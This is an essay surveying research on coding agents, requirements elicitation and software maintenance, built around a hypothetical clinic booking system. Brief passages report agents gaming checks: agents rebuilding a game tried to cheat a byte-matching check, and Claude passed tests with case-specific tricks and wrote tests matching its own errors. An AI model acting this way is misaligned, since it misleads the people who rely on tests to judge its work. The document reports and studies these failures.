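The freelance jobs behind SWE-Clar give some evidence about when clients reveal what they want. Li and colleagues looked at requirements missing from the client's first request and found when each became explicit in the messages. On average, 69.2% of these requirements appeared in the first quarter of the time between the first and last messages. At a steady rate, the figure would have been 25%.

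This supports asking most questions at the start, but about three in ten of the requirements still came later. The timing may also depend partly on when the freelancers asked. The messages do not show when coding began, so clients could have raised some of the early requirements after seeing a first version of the software. When a client changed a requirement, the researchers used only its final version, so we can learn little from the figure about changes of mind.

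Li and colleagues also tested whether agents do better asking all their questions before coding or asking as they go. Mixing questions with coding cut Luna's pass rate from 49% to 26% and Flash's from 39% to 13%. These agents also understood the requirements less well at the end. The researchers suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with newer answers.

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when stronger models made changes to existing code. The researchers ran each of 75 tasks from established tests in two ways. In one, the agent received all the requirements at once. In the other, a simulated user began with a vague request, inspected the agent's work, and revealed further requirements one at a time. The researchers modelled this user on the most common type in records of real sessions, an experienced developer who writes short messages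 and criticises details.

Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when given complete requirements and 26.7% when the requirements arrived gradually. GPT-5.5's score fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. Gradual requirements also made the tasks two to three and a half times as expensive for these two models. Both models now have successors. The test included only 75 tasks, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

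The best models often worked out the goal well but had difficulty later. Some covered more than 80% of a task's hidden aims in their first plan, although another model scored the plans and its scores were probably too high. A review of 287 failed attempts assigned one or more causes to each. About a third of the causes were technical mistakes, and about another third were requirements that the user had stated earlier but the agent never implemented. Misunderstandings made up about 14%. Another 12% were faults in the test, where the simulated user had failed to mention something necessary.

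A person who gives an agent requirements piecemeal can therefore expect worse results than one who states them all at once, at least with those models. Better record-keeping may be the remedy, since an agent might not forget a requirement from the third message if it had to update and reread a specification. But these experiments can't settle the dispute with the rival view. They measure the harm when requirements arrive late but leave out the main benefit people claim for building early, which is learning from a trial version, because the simulated client has a fixed list of requirements.

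Records of real sessions come closer to that benefit, because the users did see the work in progress. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turned 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions with coding agents into repeatable tasks. A simulated user pursues the original user's aims but speaks only when the new agent's progress calls for it. Four human judges could not reliably tell the simulated users from the real ones.

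Wu and colleagues measured how much correction each agent needed, counting an explicit correction as 1 and a hint that something might be wrong as 0.2. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of seven models, passed 63% of the tasks and needed 1.38 corrections per task on this measure. The weakest, MiniMax-2.7, passed 40% and needed 2.17. Models that passed more tasks tended to need less correction (correlation −0.92).

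So people spend less effort correcting agents as models improve, though even the best of these models needed more than one correction per task. The measure doesn't count new requests, so it leaves out cases where a user saw the first version and realised that she wanted something else. There is no reason to expect this to happen less often with better models. Wu and colleagues also chose sessions with clear goals and outcomes, which probably excluded many in which the user was still working out what to build.

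### Projects built wholly by prompting

In 2026 Giuseppe Destefanis, a software researcher at University College London, used Claude Code to build a platform for analysing data from software projects, and recorded every prompt he gave it. He finished in five days, using 552 prompts and writing none of the code himself. The platform had 118 Python files and more than 200 tests. *The New Engineering Judgment* (Russo, 2026) summarises his paper on the project.

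He used the first 98 prompts, 18% of the total, on requirements, architecture and a plan of work, before any code existed. These prompts produced the 68-page document that Hultberg found excessive. The document was useful, though, because a model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, and one session of 222 prompts exceeded that limit more than ten times. Each time, Claude reread the document to recover the design, which addresses the forgetting that Raghavendra and colleagues observed.

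The other 454 prompts came after coding had begun. Across the whole project, 79 prompts gave direct technical guidance, such as diagnosing a fault or correcting the data model. The most persistent bug was about which charts to show in which session. Claude had failed to fix it over more than 15 prompts, and Destefanis solved it by stating the rule in one plain sentence. He also tested the system before accepting each set of changes. His judgement was needed throughout, but the number of prompts doesn't show how much thought went into each. One early prompt about architecture may have mattered more than ten later ones about charts.

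*Prompt-Driven Development with Claude Code* (2026) describes a project with far less planning, which produced a 7,420-line toolkit for text-based user interfaces in about ten hours of work. Of the 107 prompts, 72 were for bug fixes, 21 were for features, and only four gave guidance on architecture. Such toolkits have familiar parts, such as windows and buttons, so the model probably needed little help with the overall design. Both projects used models that are now out of date, and newer ones would presumably need fewer prompts about bugs.

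In larger records, people decide what to do more often than how to do it. Anthropic found that people make about 70% of the planning decisions in Claude Code sessions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, and about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. These are averages over sessions of every kind, so much of that planning happens long after a project has started. It is often informal, too. *Codified Context* (2026) describes 283 sessions on one code base, of which only about 13% followed a cycle of planning, execution and review. In the rest, the developer went directly to building or debugging, with the project's standing documents already loaded for the agent.

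Destefanis was building a tool for research he understood, so he already knew the requirements and used his 98 opening prompts to turn that knowledge into a design. The clinic's developer would have to spend part of the design time finding out what the manager, the receptionist and the bookkeeper know, which is the hardest part of the commission.

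## What a mature system records and what it leaves out

Five years after its release, the clinic's booking system contains much of what its developer once had to find out by asking. The code allows at most three appointments at a time and prints the referring doctor's name on one insurer's invoices. The tests cover cases that have gone wrong before, the bug reports hold the staff's complaints, and the server's logs show which pages the receptionist opens every morning. An agent can read all of this in minutes. People who think human judgement matters less in a mature system rely on such records, and their argument has four premises:

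1. The system already meets most of its users' requirements, because they complained about the others and somebody fixed them.
2. An agent can find out what the system does by reading and running it.
3. If a change breaks something users need, a comparison of the old and new behaviour will reveal it.
4. Most changes are meant to leave most of the system's behaviour alone.

If these hold, an agent can keep the clinic's limit of three bookings at a time without being given the reason for it, and a test will show whether it has done so. People then need to describe only the new behaviour they want.

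The first premise is slightly too strong, because people often work around a fault without reporting it. If the program has no way to mark a patient who can't climb stairs, the receptionist may keep a list on a sticky note that no agent will read. Still, a system that people have used daily for five years probably has nearly everything they need.

### Rebuilding old games

The argument works best when people want exactly the old behaviour, as when they rebuild a video game. Publishers sell games as machine instructions and keep the source code private. Hobbyists "decompile" a game by writing source code that produces the same game, so that they can alter it or run it on newer computers.

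Reverse engineering a game of moderate size used to take several volunteers years, according to the pseudonymous administrator of decomp.dev, a website for such projects. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the site announced its closure on 15 October because AI had made the work so easy that the community had broken down. The administrator credited recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, but said that good results still took guidance and code reviews from people, and complained that others rushed out versions that barely worked.

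Models have improved quickly at understanding compiled programs. On SRE-Bench, a test built from private programs, Astra fully solved 88.0% of the challenges on the first attempt and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9%, according to OpenAI figures quoted in *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026).

TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* gives another reason for the sudden success. Most of the projects in the news aim for a "matching" decompilation, in which the new source code compiles to a program identical to the original, byte for byte. A computer can check this without human help, so an agent can keep retrying for hours. According to the article, volunteers had also already spent five or six years on many of these games, and AI is largely finishing the last part.

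One project shows what happens without such a check. Maurice Heumann and several helpers spent three months using agents to rebuild a first-person shooter. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* from 2009. Heumann (2026) writes in *500+ Billion Tokens Later* that in the first month, three agents rewrote functions and a fourth reviewed their work. They got through about 80% of the game, which started, showed its menu and loaded maps. The code was very readable, but much of it was wrong. The agents had invented some logic and removed other logic as unnecessary. They had also replaced simple reads of the game's settings with a far slower lookup.

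The reviewing agent let these changes through because nobody had defined what counted as correct. Heumann had also asked for modern code that would run on other systems, so a departure from the original could be either a mistake or an improvement. When an agent wrote a comment to justify a departure, the reviewing agent tended to accept the comment without checking the original.

Heumann then postponed the modernisation and added an automatic check that compared each rebuilt function with the original. The agents at first tried to cheat the check, Tom's Hardware reports, but the project now has 99% of the game's functions, and 83% match byte for byte. The agents could examine the finished game from the first day, but they made good use of it only after a person had decided that the aim was an exact match and given them a way to test for one.

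Even code that compiles to exactly the same bytes as the original recovers only part of what the programmers wrote. Chris Lewis, who rebuilds Nintendo 64 games, wants code that produces the right bytes and that a developer of that era might plausibly have written (quoted in Willison, 2025). Compiling discards the programmers' comments, so a byte-for-byte check can't show whether anyone has recovered the reasons behind the code.

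### Replacing an engine that customers depend on

Mature software with paying or dependent users is a harder test. Apache SkyWalking is a nine-year-old open-source system for monitoring other software, with hundreds of installations in active use. Its users write short expressions to specify what it should measure. *Agentic Vibe Coding in a Mature OSS Project* describes how a maintainer used coding agents to replace the engines that ran these expressions. The work changed about 77,000 lines in ten major pull requests over about five weeks. By conventional estimates, it would have taken a senior engineer five to eight months.

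The old engines served as the specification. The maintainer's tests ran more than 1,290 expressions through both the old and new engines and required identical results. Every pull request also had to pass tests that started the whole server with real storage. Claude Code wrote most of the code, and Google's Gemini and OpenAI's Codex reviewed it.

Before any of this, the maintainer had decided what the agents could change. They could rebuild the internals completely, but every metric name, configuration key and piece of user-facing syntax had to stay the same, because customers' dashboards and alerts depended on them. The maintainer thought this decision took deep knowledge of the code and its users. An agent could have avoided much of the danger by never changing anything visible from outside, but that rule would have been too strict for any part of the interface that no customer used. The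 code alone doesn't show which parts those are.

Code that passed its tests was not always good. Claude sometimes passed a test with a trick that handled only the case being tested, or wrote code that didn't fit the design of the rest of the system. It also wrote tests whose expected answers matched its own mistakes, some of which Codex caught. When the plan conflicted with the existing code, Claude tended to improvise and carry on. The maintainer regularly had to stop it, correct the plan and start again. This is one person's account of one project, and it doesn't include how often each problem occurred.

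In both the games and SkyWalking, people wanted the new program to behave like the old one, so the fourth premise held almost completely. The clinic's developer would be in the same position if she moved the booking system to another programming language, but not if the manager asked her to add the back-pain class, because the old program can't show how that class should work.

### Knowledge that stays with the programmers

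In *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) gives the classic reason to doubt that a program and its documents are enough. He argues that the main product of programming is the programmers' own understanding, which he calls a theory, a term he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

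Naur names three abilities the programmers have that go beyond anything in the documents. They can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world. They can say why each part is the way it is. When somebody wants a change, they can see how it resembles what the program already does, and so where it belongs.

His main example is a compiler that one group of programmers had written and another group wanted to extend. The second group had the full program text with notes, much written discussion of the design, and the first group's personal advice. In several major cases, it still proposed patches that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documents. The patches would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. The original programmers saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure.

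Naur concludes that a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up, even if the program keeps running. He considers it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documents alone. He thinks a new team should usually throw away the old program text and solve the problem afresh, which would cost no more and might cost less.

The clinic's rule against booking new patients late on Thursdays is a small example of what he has in mind, because the code contains the rule but not the reason for it. If the clinic still lends out its largest room at that time, an agent that deletes the rule will send patients to a room that another practice is using. If the arrangement has ended, an agent that keeps the rule will turn patients away for no reason. A comparison with the old behaviour would favour keeping the rule in either case.

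Some of Naur's argument is less convincing now. He held that nobody could reduce the programmers' sense of similarity to rules, just as nobody could state rules for recognising a face. That may be true, but today's AI models learn to recognise faces from examples, without stated rules. His example also doesn't clearly show a limit on AI, because the second group overlooked facilities that the documents described, and a model that read every page might have used them. Naur also relied on a few cases he had seen or heard about, and ran no experiment.

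His point about the world still holds. The arrangement with the other practice was never in the program, so reading the program more carefully can't recover it. His advice to start afresh is much easier to follow now that an agent can write the new version, but that version will lose the Thursday rule and the line for the insurer unless somebody lists them first.

### Working code in a changed world

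A program can also keep meeting its specification after the facts behind the specification have changed. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a navigation unit whose software was practically the same as the software that had worked well on the earlier Ariane 4.

One routine worked out the unit's alignment before launch. On Ariane 4, the routine ran for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so it continued after lift-off. This allowed engineers to restart the countdown after a very late hold without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it. The project kept it anyway, and the Board presumed this was because nobody wanted to change software that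 worked.

Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. The routine calculated a value related to that speed and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't hold a number above 32,767. About 37 seconds into the flight, the value exceeded that limit and the conversion failed. The unit then shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer read the unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered off course and broke apart.

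The programmers had found seven variables that might cause this type of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, believing that those values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Board found no reference to these reasons in the source code. The project's partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, and nobody tested the unit with that trajectory. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault.

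This is a serious problem for the third premise. Engineers comparing the reused software with the original would have found no difference, because it did exactly what it had done on Ariane 4. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the software still met S, but W had changed. The unit's requirements left out the new trajectory, although that information existed. An agent that had it could probably have found the fault by calculating how large each variable would get, but someone would have had to provide it, or the agent would have had to ask what was different about the new rocket.

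The clinic could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If it moves to a building with five treatment rooms, the program will still allow only three appointments at a time. Every test will still pass, and two rooms will stay empty until somebody asks why.

### How much maintenance brings new requirements

The fourth premise, that most changes should leave most behaviour alone, can be true even if every change contains something new. Adding the back-pain class leaves reminders and passwords unchanged, but somebody still has to find out whether patients pay for it by the session or by the course. The amount of judgement that maintenance requires therefore depends partly on how much of the work adds something new.

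Researchers have long followed E. Burton Swanson in calling repairs "corrective" maintenance and adaptation "adaptive" maintenance. His third type, "perfective" maintenance, covers improvements, including features that users ask for. In 1978, Lientz, Swanson and Tompkins published a survey of 69 maintenance managers, who attributed 60.3% of the effort to perfective work, 18.2% to adaptive and 17.4% to corrective. The other 4.1% fitted none of the types.

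These figures suggest that repairs are a small part of maintenance, but they are weak evidence. A manager's estimate can differ from what programmers do, so *Determining the Distribution of Maintenance Categories*, by Schach, Jin and colleagues, contrasts the figures with data from the repeated maintenance of three products. Perfective work also includes better documentation, which needs no new requirement. Researchers use the terms differently, too. According to *Towards Software Analytics* (2019), Mockus and Votta counted new features as adaptive and used "perfective" for restructuring code to make later changes easier.

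Reliable newer figures are scarce. *Overview of Software Maintenance and Evolution*, a university teaching page, gives the usual textbook shares of 50% for perfective work and 21% for corrective, but notes that they come from studies in the early 1980s and probably no longer hold. The broad definition of maintenance is still in use. *On the Use of Commit Messages for Corrective Software Maintenance* (2026), for example, lists new features among maintenance activities.

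Late requirements include needs missed at the start as well as new features. The GAO, the US Congress's auditor, reported in 1981 that modifications made up about half of all maintenance work. Some of them adapted software to changing needs, but others were necessary only because nobody had properly identified the users' needs at first. Part of what people call maintenance is therefore elicitation that should have happened earlier. This supports the view that careful work at the start saves effort later, but somebody still has to do the elicitation when the early work falls short.

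A mature system does make those requirements easier to elicit. The clinic's staff can point at a page and say what is wrong with it, which they couldn't do when they had only a paper diary. The developer can also search five years of bookings to estimate how many people a back-pain class might attract, but she still has to talk to the practitioners who will teach it.

### Agreements between parts of a program

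The missing information discussed so far is mostly about the world outside the software. Large programs also depend on unwritten agreements between their own parts. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how these agreements affect coding agents and whether an agent can learn them.

The researchers used KoCo-Bench, a set of programming tasks from 25 specialised projects, most of them to do with building AI systems. In each task, an agent writes a missing function, which must pass every test. DeepSeek-V3.2, working through an agent called OpenHands, passed 19.1% of the tasks. When the researchers gave the agent the source code of everything that the correct function relied on, the pass rate rose to roughly 23%. Adding summaries of that code, which the agent had written after exploring the project, improved the result only slightly.

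One failure shows why reading was not enough. The agent had to write a function that sets up a search engine for documents. The engine converts each passage and each user's question into a list of numbers, then finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. In this project, the code for questions put each one into a standard template before converting it. Passages needed the same template, or the two sets of numbers would not be comparable. The agent didn't apply the template to passages, so its program ran without an error but gave worse search results.

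A second hidden agreement applied to the same function. The function received a connection to a language model and had to list it in a shared directory, where other parts of the project looked it up. The agent passed the connection to the search engine but never listed it, so the other parts silently used a default model and gave wrong results. The agent's written reasoning showed no sign that it suspected a gap, so it had no reason to look for either agreement.

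Jiang and colleagues' remedy, PRAXIS, has an agent practise on the project before it does real work. The system removes the body of an existing function and has the agent write a replacement. It runs the agent's version and the original on the same inputs and reports every difference. The agent revises its version up to three times, then records lessons such as "passages need the same template as questions". PRAXIS attaches each lesson to the part of the code it concerns and to related parts. When an agent later opens one of those parts, PRAXIS shows it the lesson, even if the agent would not have looked for help.

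PRAXIS raised the pass rate from 19.1% to 32.1%, and the best rival method reached 27.5%. The percentages fit a total of 131 tasks, so the lead over that rival was only six tasks. The gain also varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 improved from 16.0% to 42.8%, while Qwen3.6-Plus went from 26.0% to 27.5%. On a separate set of repairs to scientific software, PRAXIS raised the success rate from 27.2% to 31.2%. GPT-5.5's successors may need less help from PRAXIS.

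Two engineers sorted a sample of 75 lessons by type. About 35% were business rules particular to a project, 24% were patterns for using its functions, and 23% were unstated assumptions about what one part passes to another. Another 15% were about handling errors, and the rest were about style.

Jiang and colleagues' agent recovered the lessons from the code without speaking to a developer. This suggests that much of this knowledge, which they describe as tacit and existing only in developers' minds, can be recovered from the code. The template was already in the project, and an agent could discover that it mattered by leaving it out and seeing what changed. This supports the second premise, if we add that an agent may have to experiment with a program as well as read it.

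The method can recover only what the existing code implies. An agent that practised on the clinic's system would learn that a function for finding free slots must refuse new patients after three o'clock on Thursdays. It would record this as a project rule and tell every later agent to follow it, even if the clinic no longer lent out the room.

### What maintainers want beyond passing tests

Maintainers can refuse a change that passes every test. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often they would. The study started from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent solves a problem if its change passes the project's tests.

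METR recruited four active maintainers from three of those projects: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (which produces documentation) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of the problems. The code came from five models: GPT-5, three earlier Claude models and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the five. Nobody told the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a pull request. They had to say whether they would merge it or ask for changes, and why.

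Maintainers can be strict with people too, so METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by that figure. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, for instance, the adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The human changes all passed the automated tests, so the test scores needed no adjustment.

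After this correction, the share of changes that maintainers would merge was still about 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed. METR also converted the results into time horizons, which for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about 50 minutes based on the tests and about eight minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. These horizons are imprecise because the problems vary too little in length.

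The maintainers gave three main kinds of reason for rejecting a change that had passed:

- The code was of poor quality, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's standards.
- It broke something else in the project.
- It didn't properly solve the problem it was meant to solve.

In the last two, the tests were an incomplete record, since the change damaged or lacked something people needed and no test detected it. Poor quality is different because it concerns the project's standards, which are requirements of the maintainers, who will have to read and change the code for years. A user might never notice if a change ignored them. Some standards are in a style guide, and an agent could infer others from the surrounding code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

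The study doesn't show that agents are unable to satisfy maintainers, because each had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR thought better instructions could probably solve many of the problems with quality and standards. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks. On the other hand, METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made acceptance easier. The rate at which maintainers accepted agents' work seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but that result was uncertain and largely disappeared when METR counted only the best models of their time.

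All five models are now more than a year old, so the gap may well have narrowed. The maintainers also rejected almost a third of the human changes, even though somebody had once approved every one of them. Whether a change is accepted depends partly on who reviews it, so no agent could learn a single fixed standard from the records.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of tasks taken from the histories of real projects. The agent reads a description of a feature and writes the code, which must then pass tests the agent hasn't seen. On the 731 public tasks, the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

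OpenAI first used an automatic filter to pick out 286 suspicious tasks. Coding agents with access to the project then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed every suspicious task. The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the full set, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

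Two of the four common flaws were gaps between the description and the tests. In some tasks, the tests checked for implementation details that the description never mentioned, so a correct program could fail. In others, the description omitted a requirement that the agent could not reasonably have inferred. The investigating agents studied the nearby code and the project's conventions to tell such gaps from ordinary vagueness, so these tasks are good examples of requirements that a mature project's records don't contain, at least not in any form available to the agent. The other two flaws were descriptions that pointed to the wrong behaviour and tests that checked too little, so an incomplete feature could pass.

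OpenAI blames how the tasks were created. People wrote the original descriptions and changes for one another, often during long discussions between maintainers and contributors, and the tests were meant to check one particular solution. Someone who had followed the discussion would know what the tests checked for. The benchmark gave the agent the description without the discussion, and the agent had no way to ask the maintainer questions, which it could do on a live project.

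## What happens when agents keep changing the same code

METR's maintainers judged one change at a time, as most tests of coding agents do. The clinic's booking system will go through hundreds of changes, and each becomes part of the code that the next one has to fit. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) defines "technical debt" as the future burden of changes that satisfy an immediate need. Agents might add to this debt faster than people do, but it might also matter less if they can do the later work despite it.

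### One function, three requests

Suppose the clinic's program has a short function that goes through tomorrow's appointments and texts each patient a reminder. Three requests follow over a year, and each goes to a new agent that has only the code to work from.

1. Patients without a mobile phone should get an email. The agent adds a condition.
2. The back-pain class starts, and every member needs a reminder. The agent copies the lines that choose between text and email, and puts the copy in a loop over the members.
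3. Patients may choose a reminder one or two days ahead. The agent makes the function look two days ahead, and adds a check of the patient's choice to the lines for single appointments.

The function now works like this:

```
for each appointment in the next two days:
    if it is a class:
        for each member:
            if the member has a mobile: send a text
            otherwise: send an email
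    otherwise:
        if it is as many days away as the patient chose:
            if the patient has a mobile: send a text
            otherwise: send an email
```

Each change looks reasonable, but members of the class now get two reminders because the third agent didn't add its check to the copied lines. The second agent's test still passes because it sets up a class of eight for tomorrow, runs the function once and checks for eight messages.

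Cyclomatic complexity, a common measure, counts the independent paths through a function. Here it equals the number of loops and conditions plus one, so it has risen from 2 to 3, then 6, then 7. The second agent could have moved the lines about texts and emails into a small separate function and used it for both patients and class members. The third agent could then have put its check there. But this would have been extra work for the second agent, and it would have helped only if a third request came.

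Tests can make such an accident permanent. If the manager asks for more tests, an agent may write them by running the program over several days and recording what it does, including sending 16 messages to a class of eight. If a later agent removes the second reminder, a test will fail, and the agent may conclude that its repair was wrong.

Users can have the same effect. In *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, Oren Eini, a programmer who works on software that lasts for decades, cites Hyrum's law, the idea that once a program's interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours. Some members of the class, for example, may come to rely on the second reminder.

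### Benchmarks with many steps

*SWE-EVO* (2025) tests whether agents can make the changes in a new release of a real project in one step. Each release may combine several pull requests, and on average 793 tests of existing behaviour must still pass. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the changes span 21 files on average and that GPT-5 completed 21% of the tasks, compared with 65% on SWE-bench Verified. These results show that large changes are hard to keep consistent, but not whether an agent's earlier choices make its later work harder, because every task starts from code that people wrote.

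In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents work on code in rounds. They drew 100 tasks from 68 Python projects. Each task has a starting version and a target version of the code, on average 233 days and 71 recorded changes apart. In each round, an "architect" agent looks at which of the target version's tests the current code fails and writes up to five requirements, and a "programmer" agent changes the code to meet them. This repeats for up to 20 rounds.

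The score for each round measures progress towards the target. If the starting version passes 80 tests and the target passes 100, code that passes 90 has closed half the gap and scores 0.5. Code that passes only 60 has broken a quarter of what worked and scores −0.25. The final score is a weighted average:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ

where aᵢ is the score for round i and γ is at least 1. When γ is greater than 1, later rounds count for more, so an agent loses points if its early work makes later work harder.

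Chen and colleagues tested 20 models, none newer than early 2026. Most got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without ever breaking a test that had previously passed. Two Claude Opus models did so in more than half. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company. But the architect could always consult the target version's tests, whereas the clinic's developer has no tests from next year's program.

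*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 problems, split into 196 requests in total. An agent writes a program from scratch for the first request and extends it for each later one, so it has to build on its own design. Each request starts a fresh session, and the agent never sees the tests. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files. Later requests add JavaScript and C++, then searches by the structure of the code, then automatic fixes, then three more languages. An agent whose first version assumed Python everywhere has a lot to rewrite.

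The strict score is the share of requests after which the program passes every test, including those for earlier requests. The core score counts only tests of behaviour that the current request states or shows. Orlanski and colleagues also measured two kinds of decline in the code:

- Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other lines or match known patterns of wasteful code.
- Erosion is the extent to which complexity gathers in a few functions. Each function gets a "mass", which is its cyclomatic complexity times the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10.

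For example, a function with complexity 12 and 100 lines has a mass of 12 × 10 = 120. Four functions with complexity 4 and 25 lines each have a mass of 4 × 5 = 20, or 80 together. A program made of these five functions has an erosion of 120/200, or 0.6.

None of the 15 models in the paper got through a whole problem without failing a test. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs. In one run, the main function of a program written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight requests. The function handled seven options with seven near-identical pairs of branches, like the copied lines in the clinic's reminders. The blog post *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers* describes the same habit of copying and pasting code where a programmer would restructure it.

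Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page has results for newer models. The table compares three of them with GPT-5.5, the best model in the paper, and with 473 open-source projects that Orlanski and colleagues measured. The three newer models ran at an extra-high effort setting.

| | Strict score | Core score | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
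| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.8% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Open-source projects | – | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

Astra's code is less verbose than the average open-source project, but its complexity is still concentrated in large functions. The strict score has hardly moved, although models have improved much more on other tests. Strict scoring is harsh because one mistake in the second request can fail every later one. The hidden tests may also check unusual cases that the requests don't specify, as some tests in SWE-Bench Pro did. Orlanski and colleagues reviewed their tests to prevent this.

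Erosion also rose in 53% of the open-source projects, but more slowly than in the agents' programs, though a request for a new feature is probably a bigger step than an ordinary recorded change. When the prompt told GPT-5.5 to avoid wordy and over-engineered code, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the projects' average, but its strict score also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. With such instructions, most models' code started out better but still got worse from one request to the next.

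### Whether the next change gets harder

Untidy code matters only if it causes trouble later. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents have more trouble changing code written by an agent than code written by humans. They took 1,377 tasks from existing benchmarks and removed the bodies of the functions each task required changing. An agent rewrote the missing code, and the researchers kept its version only if it passed the tests of the old behaviour. A new run of the same model then attempted the original task twice, once on the agent's code and once on the human original.

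In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did worse on the agent's code than on human code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The average drop was about four points on repairs and eight on restructuring. When a model succeeded on only one of the two versions, it was the human version 64% of the time. Each model made one attempt per task, and all four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5) are now out of date.

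Changes in how the rewritten code checked its input or handled errors predicted these failures. Its complexity and length did not, which is a reason not to read too much into erosion scores. At the clinic, the original function for finding free slots might stop with an error if a practitioner's diary fails to load, while an agent's version returns an empty list. Both versions pass the existing tests. If a later agent builds the booking page on the second version, the page can wrongly show patients that the clinic is full. Such differences usually remained after the second change, but Patel and colleagues could trace only about a fifth of the failures to them and did not identify the cause of most of the rest.

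Agents may also be able to repair a code base whose quality has declined. In June, Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) tested whether models could rethink a document editor's collaboration feature, which kept crashing. Claude Fable 5 scored 91, between two senior engineers who scored 89 and 96. Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 33.5. The benchmark covers only one code base, but the result suggests that a team could let an agent patch code for months and then have a stronger agent restructure it.

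### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. For *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), He, Miller and colleagues searched for the files that configure this agent and found 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They matched these with 1,380 projects that had no such files but used the same main programming language and had a similar history of activity.

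They then compared how the two groups changed, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that projects add 50% more code per month after adopting Cursor, while the matched projects add 20% more over the same period. The estimated effect is then a 25% increase (1.5/1.2). The method assumes that the two groups would have changed similarly without Cursor, which is plausible because they developed similarly before adoption.

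In the first month, adopters added three to five times as much code as they otherwise would have. After two months the gain was no longer significant. Over the whole period after adoption, the average effects were:

| | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code added per month | +29% |
| Number of recorded changes per month | +3% (not significant) |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +30% |
| Complexity of the whole code base | +42% |
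| Share of duplicated lines | +7% (not significant) |

The increases in warnings and complexity lasted, but much of the growth came from having more code. In a second analysis that controlled for the amount of code, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but raised complexity by about 9%.

Projects whose complexity increased later added less code, so the debt may have helped to end the early gain. But He and colleagues estimate that complexity would have had to rise about threefold to cancel the gain, so debt can't be the whole explanation. They think many developers probably became frustrated and stopped using Cursor. Projects did continue to add code faster in months when somebody was still editing Cursor's configuration files.

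The files don't show how much anyone used the agent, and the matched projects may have used other AI tools. The models of that period were also far weaker than today's. Still, half the projects that adopted the agent had three or fewer contributors and were less than a year and a half old, so complexity can build up well before a system is mature.

### What people learn when AI writes the code

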